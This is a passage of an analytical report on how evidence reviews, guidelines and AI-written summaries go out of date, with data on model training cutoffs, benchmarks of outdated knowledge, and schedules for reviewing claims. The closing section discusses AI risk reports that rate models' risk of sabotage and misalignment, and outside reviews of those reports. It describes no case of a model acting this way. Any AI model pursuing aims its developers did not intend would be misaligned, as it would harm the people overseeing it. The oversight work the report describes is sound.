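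Cochrane and three other organisations that publish evidence reviews already require a person to be involved. Under their *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), authors may use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the review's methods. They remain responsible for the result and must report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements, including drafting text about the strength of the evidence. The statement also suggests using AI as a second reviewer, which could reduce the estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study when one person screens abstracts alone.

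A version history limits the damage from errors that get past the checks. If the publisher keeps every version with its date and the study that prompted each change, an editor can read only the sentences that changed and restore the old wording if the new wording is wrong. The page should show the date of the last search separately from the date of the last change, so that a review with an old text and a recent search does not look neglected. Cochrane is also exploring whether living reviews could publish their datasets more often, which would let other researchers use new results before anyone has rewritten the conclusions.

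Publishers also need to know how often their own system introduces errors. Tahmasebi and colleagues describe a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews, health technology assessments and guidelines. 89% had used an automation tool, but they often gave tools up, mainly because they did not know how well the tools performed. Tahmasebi and colleagues designed a Cochrane project called CESAR to measure this continuously. It borrows a design from drug trials in which researchers compare several treatments with one shared control group and can add or drop treatments along the way. Researchers can therefore add a new AI tool to the comparison without starting a new study. This is useful because a single evaluation goes out of date with the next model.

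A publisher can also estimate e directly, before the system edits anything that readers can see, by running the update on reviews for which no new studies have appeared. Any conclusion that changes is either a break or an old mistake that the system has corrected, and an editor can tell which by reading the sources. If e is 2%, a test on 500 such reviews should produce about ten breaks, which is enough for a rough estimate.

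## The case for answering from live sources instead of the model's memory

Someone may read a stored text just after the evidence has changed, however often the publisher updates it. The fourth approach avoids this by having the assistant look up each answer on the day of the question. Someone who asked about the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November could have learned of the proof and its certificate, while a summary updated monthly would have stayed out of date until 1 December.

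Errors also do less lasting damage than they would in a stored text. An assistant that misreads a document gives one person a wrong answer and goes back to the sources for the next question, although it may misread the same document again.

A model's memory starts going out of date at its training cutoff, so supporters of live sources argue that an assistant should look up anything that can change. Tests show that answers from memory become much less accurate over time, but the results on how much searching helps are mixed.

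### How old the memory of current models is

A model's memory is already months old when the developer releases the model. In the table, the count starts at the end of the month if the developer gives only a month for the cutoff.

| Model | Released | Cutoff | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | January 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 | 2 |
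| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | June 2026 | 4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 18 May 2026 | 6 |

The Claude cutoffs come from Anthropic's documentation, including *Claude Fable 5*, and the date for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The GPT-6.2 Astra cutoff comes from a listing in the software directory TrustList, *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), and the model's release date comes from Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

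A new release does not always bring much newer knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but its cutoff is only 18 days later, so its memory was older at release than GPT-6 Astra's had been. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 has the same cutoff as Fable 5.1. Older models also stay in use. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, when its memory will be more than 16 months old.

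Researchers have found no published cutoff for some developers' models. Jozefiak (2026), in *How stale is your AI?*, lists 20 models from eight developers, ten of which had a published cutoff as of 16 September. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had each published one for at least one model. Jozefiak found none for Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, though they may have published one elsewhere. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, left DeepSeek out of a test of recent law because they knew of no reliable public source for its cutoff. Among the ten models with a published cutoff, the median gap between cutoff and release was nearly five months, and the longest was almost 13 months, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

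While a model is in use, the average age of its memory is the gap between its training cutoff and its release plus half the time it stays in use. With a five-month gap and a year of use, the average is 11 months. At the Ottawa rate, about 11% of the claims that were right at the cutoff would be out of date on average, close to the 12% for claims reviewed every two years. The figure is 39% for claims that change as fast as NICE's COVID-19 recommendations and about 2% for claims with a rate of 0.02 a year.

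### Knowledge that thins out before the cutoff

These percentages are calculated as if a model's memory were complete up to its cutoff. In practice, answers on a subject often become unreliable from an earlier date, called the effective cutoff, which varies with how much people have written about the subject. Authors cite and discuss a medical guideline for years after it appears, so training data that ends in June 2026 may include hundreds of texts about a guideline from 2015 but only one or two about one from May 2026.

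Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found this pattern in the training data of OLMo 2, which its developers publish. They counted how often the titles of Cochrane reviews occurred in that data. The titles of the earliest reviews occurred most often, and the counts fell almost steadily with each later year of publication. They also tested eight models on questions based on 16,501 Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. Average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year, although the models' training data ran into 2023. The questions based on later reviews may also have been harder, but the counts suggest that a shortage of training text about those reviews explains at least part of the decline.

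A larger test of medical guidelines found a similar decline. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built the TempoMed-Bench benchmark. They started with 23,195 papers that looked like guidelines and linked successive editions on the same topic from the same organisation, which gave 3,411 guideline histories. From these they extracted 721 cases in which a newer edition substantially changed a recommendation, and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. The options were the new advice, the old advice, two plausible alternatives that neither edition recommended, and "I don't know". Language models did most of the extraction and writing, and a separate model checked the changes.

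The researchers tested 14 models without search and grouped the results by the year of the newer guideline. Accuracy declined roughly in a straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. The smaller amount of recent text in the training data may also explain why Claude Sonnet 4's scores on news events fell in two steps, the first almost two years before its declared cutoff.

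*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* compares models on 363 questions about advice that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of a US COVID-19 guideline. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2, whose training ended before the newer version, did significantly worse than later models. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 all scored over 90%.

The two results are compatible. People wrote a great deal about COVID-19 treatment, so any model trained after June 2023 probably saw the new advice many times, while most of the guidelines in TempoMed-Bench got far less attention. The COVID-19 study also compares models whose training ended well before or well after a single revision, so a gradual decline could look sudden. The researchers attribute the later models' improvement to training dates because they found the same pattern in both OpenAI's and Meta's models, but both companies' models also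 became more capable in general over that period.

An assistant that searches only for events after its stated cutoff will search too little, because its memory of a subject that few people write about may be unreliable for changes a year or more before that date.

### What models answer when the facts have changed

GPT-5 chose the newer advice on 70.7% of the TempoMed-Bench questions, the outdated advice on 15.1%, and one of the two invented alternatives on 2.9%. The rest of its answers were unusable or "I don't know". When GPT-5 chose wrong advice, it chose the outdated advice about 84% of the time, compared with about a third if it had picked randomly among the three wrong options. The outdated advice is also the most plausible wrong option, which may account for some of the difference, but most of the errors look like outdated memory rather than invention. Invented alternatives were a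 larger share of smaller models' errors. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 chose the outdated advice on 25.3% of questions and an invented alternative on 14.0%.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models should recall more guidelines. But every test question included the guideline's name and year, which patients and doctors seldom give an assistant, so everyday questions may be harder than the test.

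Vladika and colleagues also looked at questions whose answer had changed. Cochrane had published more than one version of the review for 1,535 questions, and the verdict changed between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" for 512 of them. For example, a review on long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections called for better studies in 2011, but by 2019 it had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk slightly. Without search, the eight models gave the outdated verdict for 32% to 41% of these 512 questions.

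Those figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that guessed among three verdicts would pick the outdated one about a third of the time. The researchers also scored the models against both the old and the new verdicts. Six of the eight matched the old verdicts better, but by less than five points out of 100, and Llama 3.3 matched the new ones better by 7.4 points. The models were often wrong on these questions, but it is unclear from these results how often outdated memory was the cause.

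*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriftMedQA, a benchmark built from 195 current recommendations, mostly on infections and diabetes. The researchers wrote an "outdated" version of each by hand, embedded the advice in 4,290 patient scenarios and asked seven models whether they agreed with it. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. Because the researchers wrote the outdated advice themselves, the models could not have learned it from an old guideline, so the test mainly shows how readily a model agrees with plausible but wrong advice. That is still a danger for someone who asks an assistant to confirm what a doctor told them years ago.

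The clearest evidence that models' memory goes out of date comes from German law, where an amendment takes effect on a known day and can reverse the answer to a question overnight. Prior and colleagues had a language model write 697 questions and answers about six statutes, including the civil, tax and commercial codes, and legal experts accepted 312 of them. Of these, 115 concern provisions that changed after 1 November 2024, later than the training cutoffs of the two models tested on them, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

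In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Before 1 January 2025 the objection needed a handwritten signature, but since then an email has been enough. A model that relies on the old law will tell the tenant that the objection is invalid.

| Share of the 115 questions with the right outcome | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 40% | 24% |
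| With web search | 47% | 63% |
| With statutes filtered by date | 83% | 83–87% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a coin toss would get about half of those right. Both models did worse than that from memory because the researchers had picked amendments that change the answer, so a model that remembered the old law well would usually be wrong. Neither model gave fully correct legal reasoning on any question from memory, but with filtered statutes they did so on about half. Another language model graded the answers, and its scores agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192.

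### Why search helped so much less with guidelines

Guan and colleagues also tested whether search would solve the problem. They connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to two sets of tools for finding biomedical literature, ToolUniverse and Biomni, and asked the same questions again. The change in accuracy ranged from −3.15 to +14.14 points. The largest gain was on questions about what an older edition had recommended. The changes were much smaller for current advice, which matters most here.

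| Accuracy on current advice | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| With ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 85.3% |
| With Biomni | 79.2% | 76.6% |

The scores from memory are higher here than in the main results, probably because this comparison excludes unusable and "I don't know" answers. Removing those answers from the main results gives almost exactly these figures. If the scores with tools still count such answers, the table understates the benefit of searching, and GPT-5 with ToolUniverse gained nearly 15 points instead of 5.6.

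Even at face value, the results are a limited test of live sources. Many of the guidelines appeared before the models' cutoffs, so the models already answered almost four in five questions correctly from memory. Searching can help much more with changes made after the cutoff, such as the German amendments.

The quality of the search also matters. In one failure that Guan and colleagues analysed, GPT-5's tools found the correct guideline, but a general web search added documents that contradicted it, and the model answered wrongly. Outdated pages can also cause a model to miss a question it would have answered correctly from memory. For the questions on German law, web search raised GPT-5.1's score by only seven points, possibly because the model decided for itself when to search. A model that remembers the old law clearly may not search for changes to it.

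The filtered system removes both problems. A program extracts the date of the events from the question and discards every version of a provision that was not in force on that date. The model names the statute that applies. The system then finds the relevant paragraphs and gives the model their full text. It finds them either by comparing the question with their text or by having the model choose from the statute's table of contents, and the two methods performed about equally well. In a test on a subset of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially without the date filter.

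The filter also handles questions about the past, for which the newest source is the wrong one. In March 2017, for example, German police usually needed a judge's order to have a blood sample taken from a drunk driver. A law that took effect on 24 August 2017 removed this requirement for certain traffic offences. An assistant that looks up the current law will wrongly call a police officer's order from March lawful. On questions about a single provision as it stood in the past, GPT-5.2 got the outcome right 50% of the time from memory, 47% with web search and 73% with filtered statutes. Web search also did much better on recent events than on older ones.

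However, a date filter needs a collection that records when each version came into force. Germany has no official machine-readable database of past statutes, so Prior and colleagues relied on a privately run website. If its operators added an amendment three months late, the assistant would apply the old law for those three months while appearing well sourced. With live sources, the collection has to be kept current instead of the answers, so it needs its own review dates or signals that a review is due. This is easier for statutes than for medical evidence, because a legislature announces each change and its starting date, while nobody announces that a medical conclusion has expired.

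### When a lookup is worth the risk

Since a search can spoil a correct answer, looking everything up is not always best. Suppose that a remembered answer has a chance p of being out of date, that searching corrects a share f of outdated answers, and that it spoils a share b of correct ones. Searching improves accuracy if

p × f > (1 − p) × b

If the answer was right at the cutoff and goes out of date at a rate r per year, then p = 1 − e^(−ra) when the memory is a years old. Searching starts to pay once the memory is older than

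a = ln(1 + b/f) / r

The table assumes that searching corrects 80% of outdated answers.

| Share of correct answers that searching spoils | r = 0.02 | r = 0.126 | r = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 months | 5 weeks | 8 days |
| 3% | 22 months | 15 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 6 years | 11 months | 11 weeks |

In early December 2026, the memory of the newest Claude and GPT models is five to seven months old. If searching turns 3% of correct answers into wrong ones, these models should look up anything that changes at the Ottawa rate or faster, but can answer settled questions from memory until that memory is almost two years old. If searching spoiled 10% of correct answers, memory would also be the better choice for the Ottawa reviews until it was 11 months old.

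How often searching spoils a correct answer depends on the tools. Biomni lowered GPT-5's accuracy on current advice from 79.7% to 76.6%. Taken at face value, that means it spoiled at least about 4% of the correct answers, and more if it corrected any wrong ones. Searching a well-kept collection with a date filter should spoil fewer. The formula ignores that searching can also correct answers that were wrong at the cutoff, so the ages in the table are somewhat too high. It also counts all errors equally, so an assistant should search earlier for something like a drug warning, where an outdated answer does much more harm than a spoiled one.

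Unlike answering from memory, searching also gives the user a source to check the answer against. The formula leaves out this advantage.

### Other remedies for an old memory

Developers could shorten the gap before release or release models more often. In the example above, with a gap of five months and a year of use, cutting the gap to two months would reduce the memory's average age from 11 months to eight. Replacing the model every six months would do the same. At the Ottawa rate, either change would lower the share of outdated claims from about 11% to 8%. But the training text would still contain little about recent changes, and no training schedule would have put the Riemann proof into a model's memory by 21 November.

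Another remedy is to include today's date in the model's standing instructions, so that it can work out how old its memory is and search or add a warning if needed. A model can't otherwise determine whether it is being used a month or two years after its training ended. The date supplies no new facts, though, and models use dates poorly when they answer from memory alone. The questions on German law gave the date of the events, such as 10 February 2025, and the prompt told the models to reply that the information was insufficient if they were unsure, but GPT-5.1 never did.

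Guan and colleagues found the same weakness with guidelines. For each year from 2000 to 2026, they asked models whether they agreed with the old and the new advice, according to the latest guideline at the time. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new in the right year for only 3.6% of the recommendations. For 78%, its answers followed no consistent pattern over time. Giving a model the date is therefore useful mainly for prompting it to search.

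Telling users the cutoff is easy, and some developers already do. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists the date for several models, from August 2023 for Opus 3 to January 2026 for Fable 5, and warns that a model may not know about later events. The date helps a user who asks about last week's news, but it helps much less with a question about a drug dose, because the user would have to know that the advice had changed recently. It can also make users too confident, since models know less about the period just before the cutoff. Labeling each claim would be more useful, for example as "looked up on 5 December" or "from memory, June cutoff".

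A model can also decline to answer. In TempoMed-Bench, GPT-4o replied "I don't know" to 36.7% of the questions and gave outdated advice on 7.6%, about half as often as GPT-5, but it gave the correct advice on only 45.0%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions about recent amendments to German law and gave a wrong or only partly correct outcome on 65. GPT-5.1 declined none and gave a wrong or only partly correct outcome on 69. Abstaining works when a model is uncertain, but a change made after training doesn't make the model less certain of the old provision, which was correct at the time and may have appeared many times in the training text.

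Developers can also train a model to make better use of what it retrieves. When Wu and colleagues gave models the current recommendations, all of them endorsed current advice more often, but two small models became worse at rejecting outdated advice. The researchers then added preference fine-tuning, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Every model they trained this way scored best overall with retrieval and fine-tuning combined. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a measure of how often the model endorsed conflicting advice rose from 0.45 to 0.70 with retrieval alone and fell to 0.26 with both. Few publishers can fine-tune the leading commercial models this way, because it requires access to the parameters, and Wu and colleagues could not do it with all the models they tested.

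Searching by default for fast-changing topics fixes more of the problem than the other remedies. The developer chooses the list of topics, so the search does not depend on the model detecting that its memory may be out of date. The list could start with laws, drug safety, prices, holders of public office, software versions and the status of open problems. Subjects where the table above favours memory could have a longer delay before search becomes the default. Past rates of change alone would have left the Riemann hypothesis off the list, but a signal such as news of a proof could add a topic the same day.

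Whether an assistant searches the web often depends on who set it up. OpenAI lists web search among the tools developers can use with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic notes that an administrator can disable search for a whole organisation. The same model can therefore give an up-to-date answer in one product and a six-month-old one in another. A publisher that uses a model to write guidance should check this setting first and require the draft to state when the search was done.

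## Whether rates measured in medicine carry over to AI-written text and guidance about AI

Review intervals, backstops and the choice of topics to look up all depend on how fast a subject changes, and nearly all the measured rates come from medicine. The four views first disagree about whether those rates hold elsewhere. If they do, a publisher can use them in the square-root formula to set a review date. If the rate is unknown or keeps changing, a fixed date is guesswork, and the publisher has to rely more on signals or live sources. No published study has followed a set of AI-written summaries and recorded when each one went out of date, so anyone who applies the medical rates to them has to argue that the rates carry over.

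The argument for applying medical rates to AI-written text is that evidence changes at the same speed whoever has written about it. If a large trial overturns the advice on preventing strokes, a language model's summary of that advice goes out of date on the same day as a doctor's. The Ottawa rate of 0.126 a year is therefore a reasonable first estimate for AI-written text on medical subjects. AI-written text can still differ from a doctor's in how old the evidence is when the text appears, and in how long people go on using the text after the evidence has changed.

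### Survival curves outside medicine

The closest equivalent for general reference text is a set of Wikipedia survival curves in *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), which show how long each kind of content lasted before an editor replaced it. The last column converts the median survival times into yearly rates, assuming a constant rate.

| Kind of content | Median time until replaced | Share ever replaced | Rate per year |
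|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentences | 46 days | 94% | 5.5 |
| Body sections | 93 days | 68% | 2.7 |
| Infobox fields | 3,740 days | 40% | 0.07 |
| Categories | none replaced | 0% | 0 |

In these data, an opening sentence counts as replaced when an editor rewrites it for clarity, even if the old sentence was correct, so the 46 days mostly measure how often people edit. Infobox fields, the entries in the panel of facts beside an article, are a better guide because they hold items such as chemical formulas and gene identifiers, which editors have little reason to reword. Their rate is about half the Ottawa rate, but it may include corrections of facts that were wrong from the start.

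Web pages have the same problem. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a system that stores answers to web questions and estimates when each one becomes too old to reuse. It assigns a half-life of 22 days to historical and definitional facts, 16 days to company and policy facts, 15 hours to financial and news facts, and three hours to live scores and prices. The 22-day figure describes how often the pages change. If it were the half-life of the facts themselves, only about one historical fact in 100,000 would still be true after a year. The data on page changes also had gaps. Some of the fastest-changing pages, such as live scoreboards, blocked the researchers' automated visits, and fast-changing subjects at first looked more stable than slower ones.

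Neither source gives a rate at which claims go out of date, but both suggest that a single rate for all text would be badly wrong. On Wikipedia, the rates for body sections and infobox fields in the same articles differ by a factor of 40.

### How much age a summary inherits

A language model that searches the original trials and summarizes them the same day avoids the publication delay. But a model that searches for a medical answer often finds a review or guideline, and its summary is then only as current as the literature search behind that document.

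A summary that a model writes today can already be out of date, because its sources are older. Suppose it draws on a review whose last search was 1.4 years ago, the median delay for the Ottawa reviews. At the Ottawa rate, the chance that the review is already out of date is 1 − e^(−0.126 × 1.4), or about 16%. The true figure may be lower, because 0.126 is an average over the years after publication, and only about 7% of the Ottawa reviews had a signal 1.4 years after their search. If the summary depends on five such reviews, and they go out of date independently, the chance that at least one is already out of date is between 30% and 59%.

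The loss grows when texts draw on other texts. In this example, nobody along the way looks for newer evidence:

| Text | Time since the previous text | Age of the evidence | Chance it is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review appears | 1.4 years after its search | 1.4 years | 16% |
| Guideline relies on the review | 2 years | 3.4 years | 35% |
| Web article paraphrases the guideline | 1 year | 4.4 years | 43% |
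| AI-written summary of the article | 6 months | 4.9 years | 46% |

The last text carries today's date and may not mention the 4.9 years. Many review abstracts omit the search date, so a model that reads only abstracts often has no date to report. A new search at any stage would reset the count if whoever ran it looked for evidence newer than the document they started from.

Repeated rewriting can also remove details. In an experiment in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), the model GPT-6 Luna kept a summary of facts about a person and rewrote it after each of 50 sessions, under a word limit. The line about the person's favourite skincare brand was 40% of the way through the summary in session 8 and 93% of the way through by session 30. Every rewrite in the next five sessions exceeded the limit, so the program cut between 159 and 630 words from the end each time, and the line disappeared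 even though the fact had not changed. A summary that grows with each update could lose a search date or caveat in its closing lines in the same way.

AI-written text also often lacks an update notice. When NICE withdraws a recommendation, it changes the page that doctors consult. An AI summary pasted into a company handbook has no publisher, and nobody may remember which sources it came from. People therefore rely on outdated text for longer, though the rate of change stays the same. At the Ottawa rate, a summary that nobody reviews has a 47% chance of being out of date five years after its search.

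### Knowledge about AI as the fast extreme

A drug trial remains relevant partly because the molecule stays the same, whereas a study of a language model concerns a product that its developer may replace within months. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, estimate that a model family has a successor after six to nine months, while a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication.

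Researchers collected 11,628 PubMed records on language models in healthcare. For the 5,775 records with enough information, they calculated the time between the release of the newest model a study named and the study's publication. The average gap rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. The median was 21 months for randomised trials, usually the most trusted kind of medical evidence, and three months for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

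Slow research explains less of this than one might expect. Among studies of model families that developers were still updating, randomised trials were no further behind than other designs, although there were only 22 such trials. The main difference was that 62% of randomised trials had tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. Half of the trials that named a model didn't specify the version. A summary of the strongest evidence on medical AI will therefore often describe systems that developers no longer update.

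Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, looked more closely at 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, on subjects from clinical decisions to coding. On the day a study appeared, the newest model it had tested was a median of 281 days old. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the tested model families already had a successor, and only three studies had clearly rerun any of their tests on one. One journal article came out three days after acceptance, and its newest model was still about 287 days old. Iacono picked the studies by hand for variety, so these figures can't show how common the problem is beyond these 40.

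A much larger audit, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), found a similar pattern. It used a language model to classify 112,303 candidate papers and kept 18,574 that had evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. For each paper, it compared the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

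The size of that gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read gave the date of the tests. For the rest, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. When they assumed a year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. It was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model that had a score. The typical paper was behind under every assumption, but perhaps by only a third of the headline figure.

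About half of the abstracts (52.5%) also drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. These conclusions are the most likely to end up in a summary and mislead people later. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, and point out that a paper can test models far behind the best ones and still be right.

### From new models to changed conclusions

A new model is a signal that a claim may need updating, but such signals often leave the conclusion unchanged. With a successor every six to nine months, a claim about a model family receives about 1.3 to 2 signals a year, or 11 to 16 times the Ottawa rate. In medicine, changed conclusions were about a fifth as common as signals. If the same fraction applied to AI, claims about models would go out of date at a rate of about 0.3 to 0.4 a year, approaching the 0.56 a year at which NICE updated or withdrew its COVID-19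 recommendations. This is only a rough guess, because nobody has measured the fraction for AI and the medical fraction compares two different sets of reviews.

The fraction is probably higher for claims that AI can't do something, because developers build new models partly to remove such failures. Iacono gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, which came out 15 months later. The two evaluations used different prompts and tools, so the new model may not account for the whole difference. Still, a 2024 statement that language models fail most of these tasks was wrong by the end of 2025. A claim that a model can do something usually stays true after the next release, so an editor with limited time should first check claims about what AI can't do.

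The rate may also be rising. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked how many papers used each of 62 language models as research tools and defined a model's lifespan as the time its use stayed above half its peak. Lifespans were 23% shorter with each later release year. If the lifespan of claims about models shrank by the same percentage each year, a rate measured three years ago would now be too low by a factor of about 2.2, and a review interval based on it would be about 1.5 times too long.

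Two things weaken that inference. Researchers stop using models for reasons such as price, and a claim about a model they no longer use may still be correct. The method also leaves out models whose use is still growing, and the data end in 2025, so no recent model could show a long lifespan. The trend held when Trišović included only models that had been out for a minimum time, and only five of the 62 models lacked a measurable peak. Still, a publisher should treat 23% as a rough indication that the rate isn't constant.

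For text about AI, a fixed review date based on past rates is the weakest of the four approaches. Signals that text may need review are easy to find because developers announce their models. But a major release every few weeks would trigger so many reviews that waiting for signals would save no work. A publisher needs a way to tell which sentences a release affects.

### Reviewing claims instead of documents

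Iacono proposes to make the claim the unit of review. A claim's currency, in this scheme, is how well the evidence still supports it after models, tools and products have changed. An old study can contain claims that are still current, and a new one can contain claims that are not. Iacono sorts claims about AI into four types:

| Type of claim | Examples | How soon changes affect it |
|---|---|---|
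| Current ability or ranking | accuracy, leaderboard position, "AI can't do this" | soon after a major new model |
| Behaviour of a product in use | refusals, speed, cost | soon after a change to the product or its policies |
| Error patterns and their causes | kinds of failure, effects of prompts | varies; a pattern may outlast the score |
| Effects on people and institutions | trust, learning, working practices | often slowly |

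Six practices follow from this, which Iacono wrote for researchers but which would also work for an editor of AI-written summaries:

1. State which type of claim the main conclusion is, since that decides how much updating it needs.
2. Record the exact model version, the dates of the tests and the settings, tools and instructions used.
3. When a journal accepts the paper, add a note listing newer models and saying which conclusions they might affect.
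4. For a conclusion that is both important and likely to move, choose a small set of test cases in advance and run them on the new model.
5. Keep the original analysis and publish any update as a separate, dated version.
6. Name the event or date that will prompt the next review, and write results as dated observations.

Including the date in a claim takes almost no effort and keeps many claims from going out of date. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had been unable to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. That sentence is still true, but a summary that turned it into "AI can't resolve the Riemann hypothesis" went out of date on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge released the proof found with Claude.

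The small set of test cases in the fourth practice has to suit the claim. If a model answered 68% of questions correctly and an editor reruns 50 random ones on its successor, the new score has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. A sample that size can detect a jump like the one on SWE-bench but not an improvement of five points. Iacono suggests choosing the hardest, most dangerous or borderline cases instead. These can show whether a particular failure persists but can't give a new overall score.

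Checking claims separately also saves work. Suppose that a document contains four claims that go out of date at 1.0 a year and 16 that do so at 0.05, and that a year with one outdated claim costs 100 times as much as checking one claim. The square-root formula gives these results:

| | Check all 20 claims together | Check each type on its own schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for the fast claims | 3.5 months | 7 weeks |
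| Interval for the slow claims | 3.5 months | 7.6 months |
| Time the fast claims are out of date | 14% | 7% |
| Yearly cost, in checks of one claim | 139 | 107 |

Review takes about a quarter less work, and the claims that go out of date quickly spend half as much time outdated. The saving would shrink if checking a claim alone took longer than checking it with the others, for example because the reviewer had to reread the whole document each time.

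Iacono did not estimate a decay rate and calls the "half-lives" of the title a metaphor. The four types are a proposal, and nobody has tested whether two reviewers would sort claims the same way or whether a few test cases predict the result of a full rerun. Iacono lists three triggers for reviewing the paper, which are an expanded set of studies, evidence that changes the framework, or the date 17 July 2027, whichever comes first. This combination of signals and a deadline also suits medical reviews.

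### Review duties in AI safety documents

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also combines the two. It is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later.

The Code's safety chapter covers the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm. Developers who sign it agree to reassess their safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe it is no longer adequate. They also agree to update a model's safety report when something seriously weakens their case for accepting its risks, such as further training, access to new tools or a serious incident. They must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six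 months, with exceptions such as for a model that has not changed. Each report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. A regulator can check these conditions between the fixed dates, and few medical guidelines list anything similar. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* adds a commitment to keep the model's documentation up to date.

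The Code can also go out of date. When the Commission published it, an analysis at artificialintelligenceact.eu called for regular reviews of the safety chapter, for example every two years, so that developers could plan ahead. With a review every two years, a statement about what AI can do would be out of date for a quarter to a third of the time, at the guessed rate of 0.3 to 0.4 a year. But most of the Code consists of duties, such as testing a model before release, which don't depend on any particular model and should last longer.

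The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes many more statements that go out of date quickly. Its first two editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Because the field changes too fast for a yearly report, the team published two short updates between them, one in October 2025 on new capabilities and their risks and one in November on safeguards. They updated the parts that had changed most and left the rest for the next edition, which is close to Iacono's idea.

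Judgements about particular models go out of date fastest. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models deployed as of summer 2025 posed a very low but not negligible risk of autonomously taking harmful actions that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July. It raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend where the damage could be severe) from "very low" to "low". The previous report dated from February, so the earlier rating lasted less than five months.

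In October, METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Their best guess agreed with the report that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Their review appeared 97 days after the coverage date, and by then Anthropic had released newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. A judgement that depends on limited capabilities needs to be checked again for every more capable model, however careful the original work was.

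In another review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If they had, any statement that the models were below the threshold was wrong when written. Reviewing it more often would not have prevented that error, though an outside check before publication might have.

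Developers and reviewers have tried several ways of limiting how far such judgements apply. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope. This avoids writing a new report for each small release, but someone has to decide whether a new model falls within the scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March, at the top, so readers can work out how old the assessment is. In its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) promised an updated review if Anthropic changed the public report in ways that materially affected METR's opinions. The promise does not cover changes in the models.

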